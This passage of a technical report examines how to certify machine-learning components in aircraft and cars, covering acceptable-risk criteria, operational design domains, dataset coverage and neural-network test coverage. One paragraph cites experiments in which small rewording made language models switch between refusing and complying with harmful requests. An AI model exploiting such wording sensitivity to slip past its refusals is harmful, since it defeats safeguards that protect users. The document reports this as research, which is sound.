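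The Warsaw accident is better evidence for Harper's other point, about the hidden pilot. The commission found the aircraft serviceable and two people were flying it, so the accident belongs mainly among the nine-tenths not attributed to aircraft systems. If software had read the same displays and made the same decisions, the accident would have been attributed to the systems.

### Four possible replacements

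The simplest replacement requires the machine to be no worse than the average human:

machine accidents ÷ machine distance ≤ human accidents ÷ human distance

A machine that matches the average human accident rate can still be more dangerous than most drivers. Suppose 90 drivers each have one accident per million kilometres and ten reckless ones each have 11. If they all drive the same distance, the average is two, which is twice the rate of nine drivers in ten. The comparison is also unfair if the machine drives only on dry motorways while the human figure includes icy lanes at night.

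A positive risk balance asks whether society as a whole suffers less harm with the machines than without them:

harm from machines + harm from remaining human drivers < harm if everyone still drove

This counts side effects that a comparison of rates misses. If cheap driverless taxis replaced every human driver and doubled the distance people travelled, the accident rate per kilometre would have to fall by more than half. But nobody can observe the right-hand side once the machines are on the road, and an authority has to decide before then. A positive balance can also hide a transfer of risk. A system that led to a hundred fewer deaths among car occupants and sixty more among pedestrians would pass.

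Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines a risk balance with a stricter comparison to human drivers. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the government must frame its safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The principles must also aim to make road safety better "than it would otherwise be". The consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, contains the government's draft principles for deciding which vehicles to authorise. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) said that the consultation would close on 9 September and that the final statement would go to Parliament in 2027.

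The "careful and competent" standard deals with the problem of the reckless minority, and it is already the legal benchmark for human driving, as the government notes in *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. But the careful and competent driver is a legal ideal with no accident statistics. A court can apply the standard to one person's driving on one occasion, but an authority has to judge how a machine will drive in conditions it has not yet encountered.

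The draft principles approach this through behaviour. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* lists five themes: vehicle control; anticipating, perceiving and reacting to hazards; obeying traffic rules; interacting with other road users; and adapting to road conditions. Judging a car by its behaviour and by its accident rate can still give different results. A car might crash half as often as a careful driver and yet swerve at shadows, which no careful driver does. The standard needs a rule for that case.

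The fourth option is a fixed absolute rate, which needs no human comparison:

P(failure, for inputs drawn from a stated domain) ≤ δ

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that an authority choose δ and the domain, after which a statistical tool estimates an upper bound on the system's failure rate. They complain that the EU AI Act and other major frameworks require acceptable risk without giving a number for it. Drone operations already have such a number. In a comment on a proposal by EASA, S. Pizziol described a target of one fatality per million flight hours at every assurance level. If a thousand losses of control lead to one death on average, the drone is allowed to lose control once in a thousand hours. Because the target is a rate of deaths, it applies whether the cause is a seized motor or a bad decision by the planner.

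Aviation's 10⁻⁹ figure never covered errors in software, let alone errors of judgement, and no practical number of test hours would demonstrate it directly. Levy and Perl nonetheless take it as proof that numerical thresholds can work for highly complex systems. Their tool also measures something narrower than judgement. It slightly disturbs inputs that the network classifies correctly and estimates how often the answer changes for the worse. If a network never recognises a certain kind of aircraft, the estimate does not reflect that failure, because it excludes images the network already misclassifies.

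### Licensing a machine by examination

Another proposal is to examine machines the way authorities examine pilots and drivers. An examiner watches a learner drive for less than an hour, and society accepts the result even though no authority calculates the learner's failure rate before issuing a licence.

It can do so because the examiner knows a great deal about people. A learner who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will stop for one in a blue coat. Learners also understand that a child may follow a ball into the road, and they don't want to die. The test samples a few skills, and the authority knows from millions of earlier drivers what else usually comes with them. A new machine belongs to no such population, so an examiner has no basis for guessing which skills come together. It may handle every junction on the test route and fail at one with an unusual road surface.

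*Quantifying situation awareness*, a paper on drones, similarly argues that assessors can judge qualitatively how well an individual human operator understands what is going on. They get numbers once they have judged a whole population. An artificial system, however, needs a quantitative assessment from the start.

There is some evidence that a machine's test results can carry over badly. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which small changes of wording made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 per cent. They warn that approval based on such benchmarks could "falsely certify unsafe systems". The figures come from chatbot requests and don't transfer to a camera function used in runway approaches, but few people would change their minds about a harmful request because it was punctuated differently.

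Machines have advantages over people as examination candidates. Examiners can test a machine a million times in a simulator, changing one detail each time, and the results apply to every identical copy. But every copy also has any weakness the tests missed, and developers can train a machine on past tests until it passes without acquiring the general skill.

Even for people, a licence is only part of the protection. Both pilots at Warsaw held valid licences and had more than 11,000 flying hours each. The captain at the controls was completing a check flight after 90 days away from flying, and the commission thought the examiner beside him had given him too much independence.

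### A measure of acceptable judgement

All these proposals face the same gap. Engineers have an agreed way to limit how often a part may stop doing what its designers intended, but not to specify how good a decision must be when every part works. *Is product safety compatible with complex, artificial intelligence?*, a 2021 article from KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, describes the same problem for industrial machinery. At the time, there was still no settled answer on the cases in which AI might make safety decisions automatically, or the criteria for allowing it.

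Accident counts are a poor substitute because they miss the many bad decisions that end well and can include some good ones that end badly. Awareness is a closer substitute, and *Quantifying situation awareness* proposes measuring it as the probability that the system knows each relevant fact. But awareness doesn't guarantee a good decision. The Warsaw crew landed even though their displays showed the tailwind and they had talked about the wind.

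A measure of judgement would have to compare the chosen action with the others available at the time, using only what the decision-maker could have known:

excess risk = risk of the action chosen − risk of the safest available action

At Warsaw this would be the risk of landing with that tailwind minus the risk of going around, which was clearly smaller. An authority could then limit the size and frequency of this excess. To apply the limit generally, it would need trustworthy estimates of both risks in situations nobody had listed. It would also have to decide how much extra risk is acceptable to make a trip, since a car is usually safest parked.

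## Specifying a task that people can perform but cannot define

The camera function's engineers need only define a correct report of another aircraft's position. They do not need a measure of judgement, because the function makes no decisions. A pilot can tell at a glance what the correct report would be for almost any picture, but nobody has yet turned that ability into a requirement that covers every picture.

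### Drafting the requirement

According to Delseny and colleagues, ARP4754A defines a specification as a collection of requirements that together define a system's functions and attributes. For certification, the requirements must be complete, covering every situation the system will meet. They must also be unambiguous, so that two competent readers would accept and reject the same behaviour, and testable, so that a test can show whether the system meets them.

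Even simple requirements can be incomplete. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, discusses the rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light. The rule does not allow for a broken signal or a police officer waving traffic through. Engineers can add both exceptions, but the car must then be able to recognise a police officer.

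A first draft of the requirement for the camera function might be, "The function shall detect any aircraft ahead." Readers could disagree about whether "aircraft" includes balloons, small drones and paragliders, how far to the side "ahead" extends, and how quickly the function must respond. Engineers can settle these points by choosing a list of aircraft types, an angle, a range and a time limit. The requirement would still be impossible to meet, because it includes aircraft hidden by cloud and allows no mistakes.

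The next draft therefore needs a probability. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) models detection as a probability that falls in a straight line with the range r in metres:

P(detect) = y₀(1 − r/x₀) for 200 < r < 1,000, and 0 otherwise

If y₀ is 0.9 and x₀ is 1,000 m, the function should find 45% of aircraft at 500 m. The percentage measured in a test, however, depends on which aircraft the testers photograph, because a white aeroplane is easier to find against a blue sky than against a town.

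Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, wrote out what such a percentage leaves unsaid:

P(failure) = Σ 1[f(x) ≠ g(x)] · Pr(x), summed over all inputs x

Here f(x) is the network's answer, g(x) is the right answer, and Pr(x) is how often the input occurs in service. The term 1[…] is one when the answers differ and zero when they agree. Engineers need both g and Pr to complete the requirement, but Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, says that g is usually unknown and Pr may be too.

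His own example is a system that warns a taxiing crew about "No Entry" signs. Under an earlier safety analysis, its learned component may miss at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ signs per flight. The component examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if it detects one in enough of them. Suppose six detections are enough and the network misses the sign in one image out of ten. If the misses are independent, the component overlooks about one sign in 20,000, well within the limit. But the images come from the same camera moments apart, and low sun that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. If the misses always occur together, the component overlooks one sign in ten. The accuracy that engineers should demand per image therefore depends on how often misses occur together in service.

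### Training data as the specification

One way to supply g would be to define an aircraft. Delseny and colleagues tried this with "pedestrian". A dictionary gives "a person going on foot", which leaves out wheelchair users. Defining a pedestrian as a "person" instead leads to "human", and each new word needs its own definition. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes the same difficulty in formal logic. A rule that defines a pedestrian as having a head, a torso, arms and legs is precise, but nobody can apply it to a grid of pixels without first defining those body parts.

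Developers have also tried hand-designed methods for detecting aircraft. According to *AVOIDDS* (2023), which presents a dataset and simulator for this task, early versions could not find aircraft below the horizon against cluttered ground. Deep learning can, so developers now give examples instead of a definition. For *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), researchers trained a detector on 10,000 simulated images, with the other aircraft placed evenly across the camera's field of view. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) uses pedestrians to illustrate the general point that machine learning engineers specify a concept through a training set.

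Delseny and colleagues conclude that the dataset is part of the specification and must be as correct, complete and consistent as any other part. But a dataset gives answers only for the examples it contains, whereas the limiter's rule gives the answer for all 2⁶⁴ pairs of altitudes. Even for small grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, 10,000 labelled examples cover only 10,000 of about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible images. No engineer would accept a program that stored the 10,000 training images with their labels and answered "no aircraft" to everything else, but the labels do not rule it out, because it agrees with all of them.

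A network's structure and training procedure determine how it behaves between its examples. That behaviour is often what people wanted, but it can be a shortcut. Delseny and colleagues mention a well-known classifier that relied on snow in the background to separate huskies from wolves. Correct labels do not prevent this, because they identify the animal but not the part of the picture that matters. Delseny and colleagues list how to find such extra behaviours, and how to decide which to accept, among the open challenges.

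### Writing down the operating conditions

Engineers can at least limit the conditions in which the function has to be right, by defining an operational design domain (ODD). The idea comes from the car industry. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain that EASA divides it in two. An "operational domain" describes the conditions for the whole system, and a more detailed ODD describes those for the learned component, since developers use it to select and check data. EASA asks applicants to define the parameters and trace them to the system level, but does not prescribe a method. Werner and his colleagues at the German Aerospace Center proposed writing both documents as tables. An extract for the camera function might look like this:

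| Parameter | Permitted values | Related to |
|---|---|---|
| Range of other aircraft | 200 to 1,000 m | Visibility |
| Visibility | 5 km or more | Season, time of day |
| Height of sun above horizon | 5° or more | Time of day, latitude |
| Background | Sky, sea, forest, town, snow | Flight path, season |

The middle column is fairly easy to fill in. The relationships in the last column are harder, particularly when they involve something as complex as the weather.

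In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), Christensen, Köster and colleagues derived the ODD from recordings instead. Each recorded state i gets an affinity αᵢ(x), which is 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines them into

α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x))

so that two recorded states with affinities of 0.5 at some point give it 0.75. A condition belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold, which the researchers set using recordings they had held back.

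They tried the method on two experimental collision-avoidance systems, one that tells pilots to climb or descend and one that tells them to turn. Both systems already had a known ODD, so the researchers could check the result against it. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But the method accepted only 59% of the test conditions in that ODD for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain. The researchers acknowledge the more serious limitation that the method shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. A dangerous condition that appears in the recordings stays inside the ODD unless somebody explicitly excludes it.

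Neither a table of ranges nor a region drawn around recordings gives Pr, the frequency of each condition. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows why this matters with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, about four to three, accuracy is 90.7%. The two careful testers got different results because no requirement specified the mix.

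Wiesbrock's remedy is to add probabilities to the ODD, which he demonstrates on automatic trains. Engineers state how often each value occurs by itself and use functions to describe dependencies, such as how temperature depends on season. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. The customer and the developer can use the resulting model as a requirements document, and testers can draw test cases from it. Engineers still need evidence for the frequencies, and there will be little of it for rare conditions.

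### Complete and representative data

EASA wants test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Completeness means the data include every relevant combination of conditions, and representativeness means those combinations appear in the right proportions. EASA does not say what level is necessary.

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) worked out what completeness would require for the vertical collision-avoidance system. The system has only five inputs: the height difference between the aircraft, their two vertical speeds, the time until they are closest and the previous advice. Dividing each input into bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers reduced this to 192,000 by leaving out the previous advice and assuming that the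 other aircraft flies level.

They then removed combinations that could not lead to a conflict. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can close at most 533 feet in ten seconds. If a conflict means coming within 100 feet, a height difference of more than 633 feet is harmless with ten seconds left. This rule and a similar one for aircraft moving apart left 76,416 combinations. The researchers' 1.97 million rows of simulation data covered 2,001 of these, or 2.62%. They had not designed the simulations for coverage, and the method lists the gaps so that engineers can fill them. But a combination counts as covered after a single data point, even if the system gave the wrong advice there. The largest reduction also came from the assumption about level flight, which does not always hold in real traffic.

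The camera function would be much harder. Ten parameters with ten bins each give ten billion combinations, and the method does not yet handle categories that have no natural order. "Background" is such a category, and it may well determine whether the camera finds an aircraft. For categories, *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues, 2024) compares training images of emergency vehicles with a structured description of the vehicles and their features. This check can reveal that a kind of vehicle is missing from the images, but only if the description includes it.

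In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues turned to representativeness. They compared the frequencies in the data, Q, with target frequencies, P, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is zero when the data match the target and grows when the data underrepresent conditions that are common in the target. For the height difference between the aircraft, the data covered about 90% of the bins, but the divergence was 1.04. On the researchers' own scale, 0.5 or more is a failure. In most of the data, the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other in height, while the target was spread much more widely.

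The same data scored "good" on a different measure, Cramér's V. The chi-squared test, which EASA names as a possible method, was no use here, because in so large a dataset even negligible differences are statistically significant. The researchers had no representative traffic data, so the target distribution was an engineering assumption, and the "failure" could lie in the target as easily as in the data.

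The two properties also conflict. If an aircraft appears in front of a low sun once in 100,000 encounters, a representative set of 100,000 images contains about one example, far too few to test a dangerous case. Testers can collect more of these images and give each one less weight in the overall result, but they need to know the true frequency to choose the weight.

Delseny and colleagues doubt that anyone can show that a set of images from an open environment is representative. They contrast such images with a collection of nearly 90,000 mammograms, which all show the same part of the body under controlled conditions. The mammograms differ mainly in ways doctors can list, such as age, genetics and body size, but no such list exists for images from a forward-facing camera.

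### Known and unknown scenarios

A missed aircraft with every component working had no place in the failure budget for aircraft systems. The car industry does have a standard for such cases, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise because a function is inadequate, even if nothing has broken. It divides scenarios along two lines, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

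| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Tests confirm acceptable behaviour | Engineers change the design or restrict its use |
| Unknown | Nobody has examined the scenario, but it would cause no harm | Nobody has found the danger yet |

The shadow that made Leveson's demonstration car swerve belonged in the bottom right cell until the car encountered it. The standard calls such circumstances triggering conditions (Burton and McDermid, 2023, *Closing the gaps*). Developers search for them, deal with each one they find, and then argue that few enough remain. For example, they might discover that the camera function misses aircraft against snow, and either improve the network or exclude snow from the ODD.

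This is a sensible way to work, but it leaves developers without a way to decide when to stop. Burton and McDermid note that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit on how many unknown triggering conditions may remain. They consider some inevitable in complex systems, especially those that arise from unusual combinations of circumstances. A long search that finds nothing new may mean that few remain, or that the developers keep searching in the same places.

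### Deciding the right answer

Testers must know the right answer for each image, however they choose the images. Software engineers call a source of right answers a test oracle. For the limiter, the oracle can be a second program that takes the lower of two numbers. For the camera function, it is usually a person who looks at the image and draws a box around the aircraft.

Testers can establish where another aircraft was without relying on anyone's opinion, because a simulator records where it placed the aircraft, and both aircraft in a flight test can log their positions. These records do not determine whether the function should have detected an aircraft that filled three hazy pixels. If testers count every such miss as an error, no camera can pass, but if they discard images in which people see nothing, human eyesight becomes the standard. "Pedestrian" is harder to specify, because a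 position log cannot show whether somebody pushing a bicycle counts as one.

Metamorphic testing checks how a system's answers relate to one another instead of whether each answer is correct. If testers flip an image from left to right, the reported position of an aircraft should flip too, and they can check this without knowing where the aircraft is. However, a network that never reports any aircraft would also pass this test.

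In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) explicitly used human performance as the standard for correct output. They had about 2,000 people try to recognise cars in pictures altered in eight ways, such as by blur, noise and artificial frost. They scored each alteration by how much visual information it destroys, from 0 for no visible loss to 1. From the results, they derived requirements that a program can check. For frost, a network's accuracy should not fall while the alteration scores 0.84 or less, and the network should keep giving the same labels up to 0.91. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, failed on some altered pictures in which people still recognised the car.

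This is a real requirement because it has a number and a reason for that number. But it covers variations on a picture that already has a correct label, and gives little guidance on a picture of something new. It also carries over human limits, such as pilots sometimes failing to see other aircraft, which is part of the reason for wanting a camera.

### Models without a single intended function

All these substitutes assume that the component has one job. A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text, so the same network can describe a street, read a sign or suggest a speed, depending on the instruction. A vision-language-action model also produces movements for a car or robot. "Clear the table" might mean removing cups or papers, and the robot's maker can't list the right outcome for every table.

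Researchers are nevertheless putting such models into driving systems. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews several designs. In DriveVLM, the model passes its analysis of the scene to a conventional planner. In VLM-MPC, the model sets the desired speed and following distance for a conventional controller. In other designs, the model itself drives. According to the review, none has a safety guarantee built into its structure. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the models may report objects that don't exist or misread traffic, which could make a car brake unnecessarily or fail to detect a pedestrian.

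*Lumos* (2025) tries to specify at least part of the task. It represents driving scenes as graphs, with nodes for the car, the weather and possible obstacles, and generates random scenes from them. The right answer is to brake if the graph contains a barrier and not to brake if the road is empty. This solves the oracle problem, because the program that makes the scene also supplies the answer. The paper uses 200 samples for each specification. Even with no errors, 200 independent samples are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.8% at 95% confidence. That is far above the failure rates aviation allows, and it applies to one question about simple simulated scenes.

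A manufacturer would be partly right to object that it only has to specify what the model does in this car, because certifiers assess a function in its setting. It can fix the instruction, freeze the model and write an ODD for the car. But the training data can no longer serve as the specification, because the model's developers gathered them from the web for no particular task. One reason *VLM-CASE* gives for using these models is that they can reason about rare situations outside any training distribution. Excluding those situations from the ODD would lose much of that benefit, but including them would leave the ODD without a clear boundary.

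Burton and McDermid left such systems out of their proposals, which cover only machine learning for specific tasks in a well-defined context. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists robustness in rare scenarios and how to measure safety among the field's unsolved problems.

### When a domain and a dataset are enough

Engineers lack a criterion for when an ODD and a dataset together amount to a sufficient specification. One way to state it would be:

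for every system f that training could produce and that performs well enough on the dataset, the expected harm from f across the ODD ≤ δ

where δ is the harm that the authority accepts. With a specification of this kind, it would not matter which of the qualifying networks a developer happened to build, just as it does not matter which correct program implements the limiter.

Without the words "that training could produce", f could be the program that memorised 10,000 images and reported no aircraft in any others, and no dataset of practical size would be sufficient. To apply the criterion, engineers would need to know how a given kind of network behaves between its training examples, which is the problem of generalisation. The specification would then depend on the technology used to implement it, whereas the limiter's rule is the same in any programming language. The IET guide similarly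 suggests that engineers may have to consider the implementation technology while writing the high-level requirements.

Wiesbrock offers a partial substitute, which he calls a uniformity hypothesis. Engineers keep dividing the ODD into smaller cells until they can assume that the cases within each cell are alike for testing. But they can only divide it by distinctions they have thought of. If nobody separates snow-covered mountains from bare ones, all the mountain images fall into one cell, and a network can score well on average in that cell while missing most aircraft over snow.

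## Tracing requirements into a trained network and measuring test coverage

Engineers look for hidden faults in conventional software by checking test results and by examining the program itself, using traceability and structural coverage.

Suppose the limiter's programmer left in a line of code from an old experiment that outputs zero whenever the requested altitude is exactly 12,345 feet. No requirement mentions that value, so the tests probably never use it, and the limiter passes. Tracing the code back to the requirements exposes the line, and tracing the requirements forward to the code exposes any that nobody implemented.

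Structural coverage analysis provides a separate check by finding code that never runs during the requirement-based tests. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, explain that such a gap in coverage can indicate unintended functionality or a shortcoming in the requirements or tests. Engineers then have to find out which of these caused it.

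### Four tests for "(A and B) or C"

DO-178C requires stricter coverage at higher levels. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, which is called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

Take a warning that sounds if the landing gear is up (A) and the aeroplane is below 500 feet (B), or if the crew presses a test button (C). Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

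| Test | A | B | C | (A and B) or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | True |
| 2 | False | True | False | False |
| 3 | True | False | False | False |
| 4 | True | False | True | True |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes. The same is true of B in tests 1 and 3, and of C in tests 3 and 4. A decision with ten independent conditions usually needs 11 tests instead of 1,024. Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes a survey in which many aviation software developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

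MC/DC can miss errors. If the programmer put the brackets in the wrong place and wrote "A and (B or C)", the same four tests would all pass and still achieve full coverage. The warning would stay silent when the crew pressed the test button with the gear down.

### Two tests for a faulty network

Now let x₁ be the brightness of an object ahead and x₂ the brightness of its background, both from 0 to 1. A tiny network should report an aircraft when the two differ by at least 0.3. Suppose training has produced these weights:

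h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + 0.2h₂

The program reports an aircraft if y is at least 0.3. The unit h₁ responds to objects brighter than their background, and h₂ to darker ones. The weight of 0.2 should be 1. With the current weight, y never exceeds 0.2 for a dark object, so the network misses every aircraft that is darker than its background, including any dark aircraft over snow.

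A tester tries an image of a white aircraft over a dark forest, with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, and the network correctly gives y = 0.7. This image runs every statement and uses all six weights. Even if the programmer wrote "max" as an if-statement, the image takes both branches, one for each unit. A second image, with no contrast, makes the final decision false. The two images together achieve full MC/DC but don't reveal the fault.

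In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues ran ten random inputs through each of 15 real networks and reached 100% code coverage every time. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that a single test can be enough to reach 100%.

Traceability also fails. Durand and colleagues point out that different subsets of a network's parameters become active for different inputs, so nobody can trace what a single parameter does to the output. Developers can trace where the parameters came from by recording the data version, labels, settings and random seed behind each model. If somebody notices the missed aircraft, these records may show that the training images contained few dark aircraft, but they would not have drawn anyone's attention to the weight of 0.2 beforehand.

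### Neuron coverage and its successors

Pei and colleagues proposed counting active neurons instead of lines of code:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds t in at least one test ÷ all neurons

With the threshold t at zero, the forest image activates h₁ and the output neuron but not h₂, so coverage is two-thirds. To cover h₂, the tester must find an image of an object darker than its background, which is the kind of image that can expose this network's fault. But a grey object against a slightly lighter grey (0.5 and 0.6) also activates h₂, and the network correctly reports no aircraft. Coverage then rises to 100% without the tests revealing the fault.

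In early experiments, neuron coverage picked up some differences between inputs. The ten inputs that covered all the code never covered more than 34% of the neurons. In a network of 268 neurons that recognises handwritten digits, two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons, while images of different digits shared about 46. But the coverage score depends heavily on the threshold. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and reports that testers could still find erroneous corner cases after full coverage.

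Researchers have since proposed many refinements, including sign-sign coverage, which carries over the idea behind MC/DC. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes it as measuring whether a change in one neuron's sign independently affects the sign of a neuron in the next layer.

| Measure | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Each neuron's output falls in more of the k sections of its range |
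| Boundary coverage | Neurons produce outputs outside their expected range |
| Top-k coverage | More neurons rank among the k most active in their layer |
| Sign-sign coverage | More neurons show an independent effect on the next layer |
| Surprise coverage | Tests differ from the training data by a wider variety of amounts |
| Neural Coverage (NLC) | Outputs within a layer vary more, separately and together |

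### Whether coverage predicts faults

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran a large test of the original measure. They took two standard attack algorithms, which make small changes to an image until the network gets it wrong, and modified them to also raise neuron coverage. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, with over 200,000 images. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of successful attacks, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with coverage and naturalness negatively correlated in 44 of the 64 results. The researchers warn against making coverage the goal of test generation, though they do not call the measure useless.

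These "defects" were images that an algorithm had altered to fool the network, which are very different from an image of a dark aircraft over snow. The same limitation affects earlier studies that favoured coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that those studies probably found faults because they searched for adversarial images, not because their coverage was high.

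*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines NLC, a newer measure based on how much neuron outputs vary. If a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100. Adding tests on which it outputs +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so a larger test set gets a lower score. NLC avoids this by ignoring any test that would reduce the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

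The coverage measures do no better on language models. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, found that inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with mere noise. Coverage did track the variety of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations on one measure of variety and in 30 of 33 on another. Testers can therefore use coverage to notice when their tests are too alike, but a high score gives them little reason to think that few faults remain.

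Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that studies have also cast doubt on the link between ordinary code coverage and defects. But an engineer can read a line of the limiter's code that never runs and ask why it is there, while an inactive neuron contains nothing comparable to read.

### Going through the standards objective by objective

Dmitriev and colleagues asked which DO-178C objectives a trained network could meet without any change to the standard. They considered only frozen networks at level D, the lowest level with any objectives. Their workaround treats training as part of system design, so the software team receives the finished network as its low-level requirements, the detailed instructions from which programmers write code. DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C, already allows something similar when engineers design software as an executable model.

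| Objective | Applies at level D? | For a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements are accurate and consistent | Yes | Engineers write and review them as text |
| The program meets them in normal and abnormal conditions | Yes | Ordinary tests can check this |
| Tests cover every high-level requirement | Yes | Reviewers compare the tests with the text |
| Low-level requirements are accurate and traceable | No | Nobody can review the weights in this way |
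| Tests exercise the code's structure | No | Easy to achieve, but uninformative |

With this arrangement, a level D network can meet every applicable objective. The researchers considered treating the weights as a data file instead, but DO-178C would then require engineers to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which the researchers thought was impossible.

The argument is legitimate, since the standard is designed to require less when a failure would be minor. But it works only because level D does not require anyone to look inside the software, so it cannot be extended to level C. It also relies on high-level requirements that engineers can write as text and test. That is reasonable for a function such as the cruising-altitude adviser, for which Bezzecchi and colleagues report an FAA-agreed route, also at level D, but much harder for "detect any aircraft ahead".

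*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reviews the 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the automotive safety standard. Of these, 34 apply to individual software units, and about 40% of those do not apply to learned components. For instance, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a network. Other techniques, such as testing at boundary values, apply directly. Engineers can also inject faults by changing weights at random.

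Salay and Czarnecki's longer report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counts 83 methods and calculates how many remain usable under different conditions. It gives a highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one and averages the results over the four ASILs:

| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
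| A specification, but nobody can interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

The camera function lacks both a complete specification and an interpretable design. Its shares can therefore be no higher than 26% and 52%.

The percentages do not show how much each lost method matters. ISO 26262 uses structural coverage to judge whether the tests are complete and to show that the software has no unintended functionality. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki proposed using measures such as neuron coverage for the same purposes. The proposal was reasonable at the time, but later experiments give it little support. Another clause requires tests to show that a unit functions as specified, so every failed test needs careful assessment. Networks routinely fail some tests, and developers cannot correct one answer without risking changes to others.

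Tambon and colleagues describe an alternative that the FAA has proposed, the Overarching Properties. One of them, acceptability, allows parts that the intended behaviour does not require, as long as they have no unacceptable effect on safety. This relaxes the ban on unrequested functions, but engineers still have to find those functions before they can judge their effect on safety.

### Recovering a trace after training

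An engineer can find the fault in the tiny network by reading its weights. Interpretability researchers are trying to make it possible to find faults in networks too large to read. A heatmap marks the parts of an image that most affected the answer, so it could expose the husky classifier's reliance on snow. Rule extraction approximates a network with rules people can follow.

Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain how a network computes its outputs. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues found a unit in an image classifier that detects cars by combining earlier units for windows, car bodies and wheels. In the next layer, however, the network spread its car signal over units that mainly detected dogs. If one unit can serve several unrelated functions, a trace cannot simply link each unit to one requirement. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced intermediate steps inside a language model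 and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Researchers test such explanations by intervening in the network. If h₂ handles dark objects, setting it to zero should affect the output for dark objects and leave it unchanged for bright ones. They can also copy a unit's value from one image into the calculation for another and check whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts. A wrong explanation can fail these tests, so passing them is evidence for the explanation, but only for the inputs tested. Other units may matter for other inputs.

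Certification requires more, because the trace must account for the whole program. An explanation that covers most of a network may miss an unwanted function in the rest. An update may also make the explanation invalid, since Salay and colleagues warn that retraining on slightly different data can change a network's internal structure arbitrarily. No accepted standard specifies how complete or accurate an explanation must be to replace a trace link. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA asks for explanations suited to developers and users, but expects additional safety measures where full insight into a model's logic is not possible.

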